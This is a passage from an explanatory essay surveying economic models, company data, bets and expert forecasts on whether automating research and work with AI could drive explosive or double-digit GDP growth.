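Anton Korinek also co-wrote a paper with almost the opposite result, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). It models several research sectors at once, with progress in one making research in the others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, so the result means that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it.

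Two feedback loops drive this. Better technology in one sector helps researchers in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In the single-sector equation above, that requires each 1% increase in the stock of ideas to raise research input by more than 2.86%. Higher output alone falls far short, since 1% more ideas raises GDP, and with it the research budget, by only about 1%. Automated software research adds a much more direct loop, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

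Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Jones could accept this, since in his model too the way past a bottleneck is to automate it. How fast that can happen is still in dispute. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts with software research fully automated and doesn't show when that will happen.

Both papers also assume that research can go as fast as anyone likes if enough researchers work on it. Standard growth models allow this, but the economist Phil Trammell rejects the assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). Two factories that make the same robot produce twice as many robots as one factory, but two teams that make the same discovery still produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if somebody can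 divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

Trammell thinks AI research runs into this limit in two ways. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, as in biology, and a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model are especially bad at this because they share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can share code and notes instantly and need no training when they join a team, so he expects the switch from people to machines to bring a large one-time improvement.

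Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve even more slowly, growth may settle at a higher rate without speeding up further. Nobody yet knows which is right. To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

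Amodei's idea that AI could pursue many biological discoveries at once therefore works only if the AI researchers can find thousands of different projects worth doing and don't all choose the same ones.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how its own researchers use AI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

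By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. The figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI was doing four times as much research. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had far more computing power too. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these numbers suggest.

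People still made the main decisions, and agents did very little high-level planning. Agents generally succeeded at more of their tasks in July than in January, but over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Chips seem to be scarce too. In August OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, and the computing power used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Teams moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. This suggests that even in AI research, where experiments don't require growing cells, the number of experiments researchers can run would soon limit what more thinking could achieve.

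None of these figures measures the share of research that AI does, which the bottleneck formulas require. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and at no cost, research would go between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether the people it freed could move to the remaining work. The actual speedup would be smaller, because supervising agents takes time and running them takes chips.

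## Would faster science produce double-digit economic growth?

An economy that fit fifty years of ordinary 2% growth into one decade would grow just over 10% a year. So if every field sped up as much as Amodei expects biology to, and output kept pace with knowledge, growth would reach double digits. But output might well lag behind, because new ideas raise GDP only once people build things with them, and what an economy produces in a given year depends mostly on how many workers and machines it already has.

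AI could also raise output without discovering anything, by doing work that people do now. Most economists who have modelled both effects expect this automation to raise output more than faster science would.

### More workers or more ideas

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if research went no faster. Today, an economy that keeps adding machines soon has too few people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Suppose every $100 worth of robots and factories produced $50 of output a year, the economy reinvested 40% of that output, and 5% of the robots and factories wore out each year. Output would then grow by 15% a year, even with no further advances in technology.

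Limited natural resources would slow growth, but perhaps not by much. In a version of the model with land, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to things people can't make more of. If that rate is 1% a year, growth is about 1.5% when labour and land earn two-thirds of income. If land becomes the only thing people can't make more of, and earns 5% of income, growth is 20%.

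Automating research alone raises growth much less, because people still have to produce the goods. Using Bloom's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would raise the long-run rate of technical progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technical progress would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

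Growth could still be fast for a while. In the previous section's illustration, ten times the research input brought 41 years of progress in a decade. If output kept pace, it would roughly double, growing about 7% a year on average, with most of the growth in the early years. The boom could last longer if advances in chips and software speed up further research in those fields, where returns have diminished much more slowly than elsewhere. AI researchers might also invent the robots that automate production, and then the larger effect would follow.

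In its 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research group Epoch AI disputes the view, which it attributes to Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, that AI will matter mainly through research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch attributes only 0.4 points of that, about a fifth, to research and roughly half to extra capital per worker. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI could probably replace most other workers before it could replace researchers. Epoch judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need nothing beyond abstract reasoning.

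A fifth is probably too low, because some of the growth that Epoch credits to capital came from research that made machines better and so led companies to buy more of them. But Epoch also tries a much more generous assumption, that research explains all the productivity growth that extra capital doesn't. Even then, 1% more research spending raises output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour.

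### The $44 trillion scenario

The model by Korinek and colleagues is mainly about AI that does existing work. Anthropic credits the model to its Economics team and names Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory as its developers. Their paper has three scenarios for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
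| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas above the path without AI | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI researchers contribute almost nothing to these gains, as the row for ideas shows. In the extreme scenario, a little under half of the extra GDP comes from higher productivity, nearly all of it in existing work. The rest comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

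That much capital is hard to imagine by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is normally worth 3.5 times a year's output, so 56% more of it would mean about $66 trillion of extra data centres, machines and buildings. Epoch puts American investment at around $5 trillion a year, so this is 13 years' worth. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge assuming that more capital will be available than past saving rates would imply. They argue that AI needs mostly computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

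The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out catastrophes, recessions and financial crises. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, but more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

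News coverage dropped most of these qualifications. On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in Bangkok during the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He cited the extreme scenario's GDP of $44 trillion, up from about $30 trillion now. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) presented this as something the company's model was "forecasting". Clark was more careful and tied the figure to "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

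The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that he called the figure "very outlandish" but added that growth on this scale would require "new industries and inventions". The model reaches $44 trillion almost entirely without these, though a real economy may need them.

### Five assumptions and a bet

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) answers "Probably not", though Moll and Imas are very optimistic about AI itself. Benjamin Moll is a professor at the London School of Economics. Alex Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, Hassabis's company. Both write in a personal capacity.

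They start by conceding that double-digit growth is possible in theory. In the Solow model, which economics students learn in their first courses on growth, harmless-looking numbers can produce an explosion once machines no longer need workers. But Moll and Imas think this requires five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
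- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then grows explosively.

The assumption about spending is less obvious than the others. GDP growth is roughly an average of how fast each kind of output grows, weighted by what people spend on it. Suppose automated goods make up half of spending and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. GDP then grows by 16%. But automated goods get cheaper, and if their share of spending falls to a tenth, GDP growth falls to under 5%, even though output of those goods still grows by 30% a year. The money might go instead to land, to messy jobs that AI can't finish, or to what Imas called the "relational sector" on the Dwarkesh Podcast, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved.

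The worry that there will be too few buyers is old. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post on Imas's blog Ghosts of Electricity, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that the people who lose their jobs to machines also buy what the machines produce. Owners of capital could buy the output instead or invest in making more, but they would have to do so on a huge scale. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total income from work is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher.

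The fifth assumption seems unnecessary for double-digit growth if Trammell and Korinek are right that machines building machines would be enough. It matters more for growth that keeps accelerating. The other four assumptions are harder to do without, and the first requires robots as well as software.

Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which would roughly double output in that time. They say the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast. They also suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy.

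Moll has bet $40,000 on his view, on terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho, who staked $200,000, win unless inflation-adjusted US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession doesn't. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 on the other side. At these odds, they come out ahead on average if their chance of winning is above 20%, so taking the bet doesn't mean they think such growth is likely. Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, for example if the economy grew by 12% a year.

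### Weak links

An economy, like a chain, may be only as strong as its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what this would mean for growth. Charles Jones of Stanford, who also worked on the Anthropic model, is a different person from the Benjamin Jones who modelled laboratories. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes it harder to replace one task with another than in the previous section's examples.

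If AI became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a third of GDP, or about half of what workers earn, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth under their formula. Spread over ten years, that would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth. If AI became infinitely good at everything software does today, GDP would rise by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of it.

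These figures are low partly because the calculation leaves out any shift of workers to other work. If all the workers and equipment that AI freed could switch to the remaining tasks without any loss, the one-third case would raise GDP by nearly 80%. Even that would add only about 6 percentage points to annual growth over a decade.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when automation leads to new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the fast simulation starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the usual American rate, so the economy doesn't seem to be on that path yet. Both simulations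 also rely on uncertain historical data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this measurement "heroic".

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives the best reply. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea makes every task easier at once. Coey points out that inventors have the most to gain from fixing a bottleneck, so companies would direct AI research there. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, which excludes AI that improves itself. It omits digital workers too, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them. And decades of past data may be a poor guide to how AI changes the search for ideas. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

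Some models with stronger feedback produce much faster growth. In GATE, a model built by Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, explosive growth requires automating only 13% of tasks in every sector, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Yet by Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines went from doing a third of all tasks in 1950 to about four-fifths in 2023, and growth didn't rise sharply. This is a reason to doubt the low thresholds, but it doesn't refute them, because the models define tasks differently.

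The optimists' reply works best for jobs that people do at a computer. When AI has taken over those jobs, the weak links will be physical work and work that people want a human to do. AI can't do the physical work without capable robots, and robots can't satisfy a patient who wants a human nurse.

### Forecasts and results so far

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public, and forecasters with a record of exceptional accuracy to predict growth and other economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave forecasts first overall and then for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The survey was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and economists at several universities, and appeared as a Chicago Fed working paper in March.

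The median forecast was 2.5% growth a year in every group, including the AI company staff. That is half a percentage point above the usual forecasts from governments and businesses, and far below the 10–20% that Amodei has called possible. Economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so the respondents weren't assuming that AI would stall. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory, the experts expected growth of only around 4%.

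The respondents answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, and some may now expect faster AI progress. That might not change their growth forecasts much, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

So far, growth looks ordinary. The American economy grew by about 2% in 2025. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that by December 2026 the share was a quarter, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

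Most firms that use AI use it for only a few things. Korinek and colleagues conservatively estimate that AI could affect 14% of the economy's work in mid-2026 and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or roughly 1.4% of all work. Its use would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years to reach the 30% in the extreme scenario.

AI is widely used in software development, but the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code is only one step in making a program, and people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. The gap may narrow as companies reorganise those other steps, and some of the extra code may belong to unfinished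 products.
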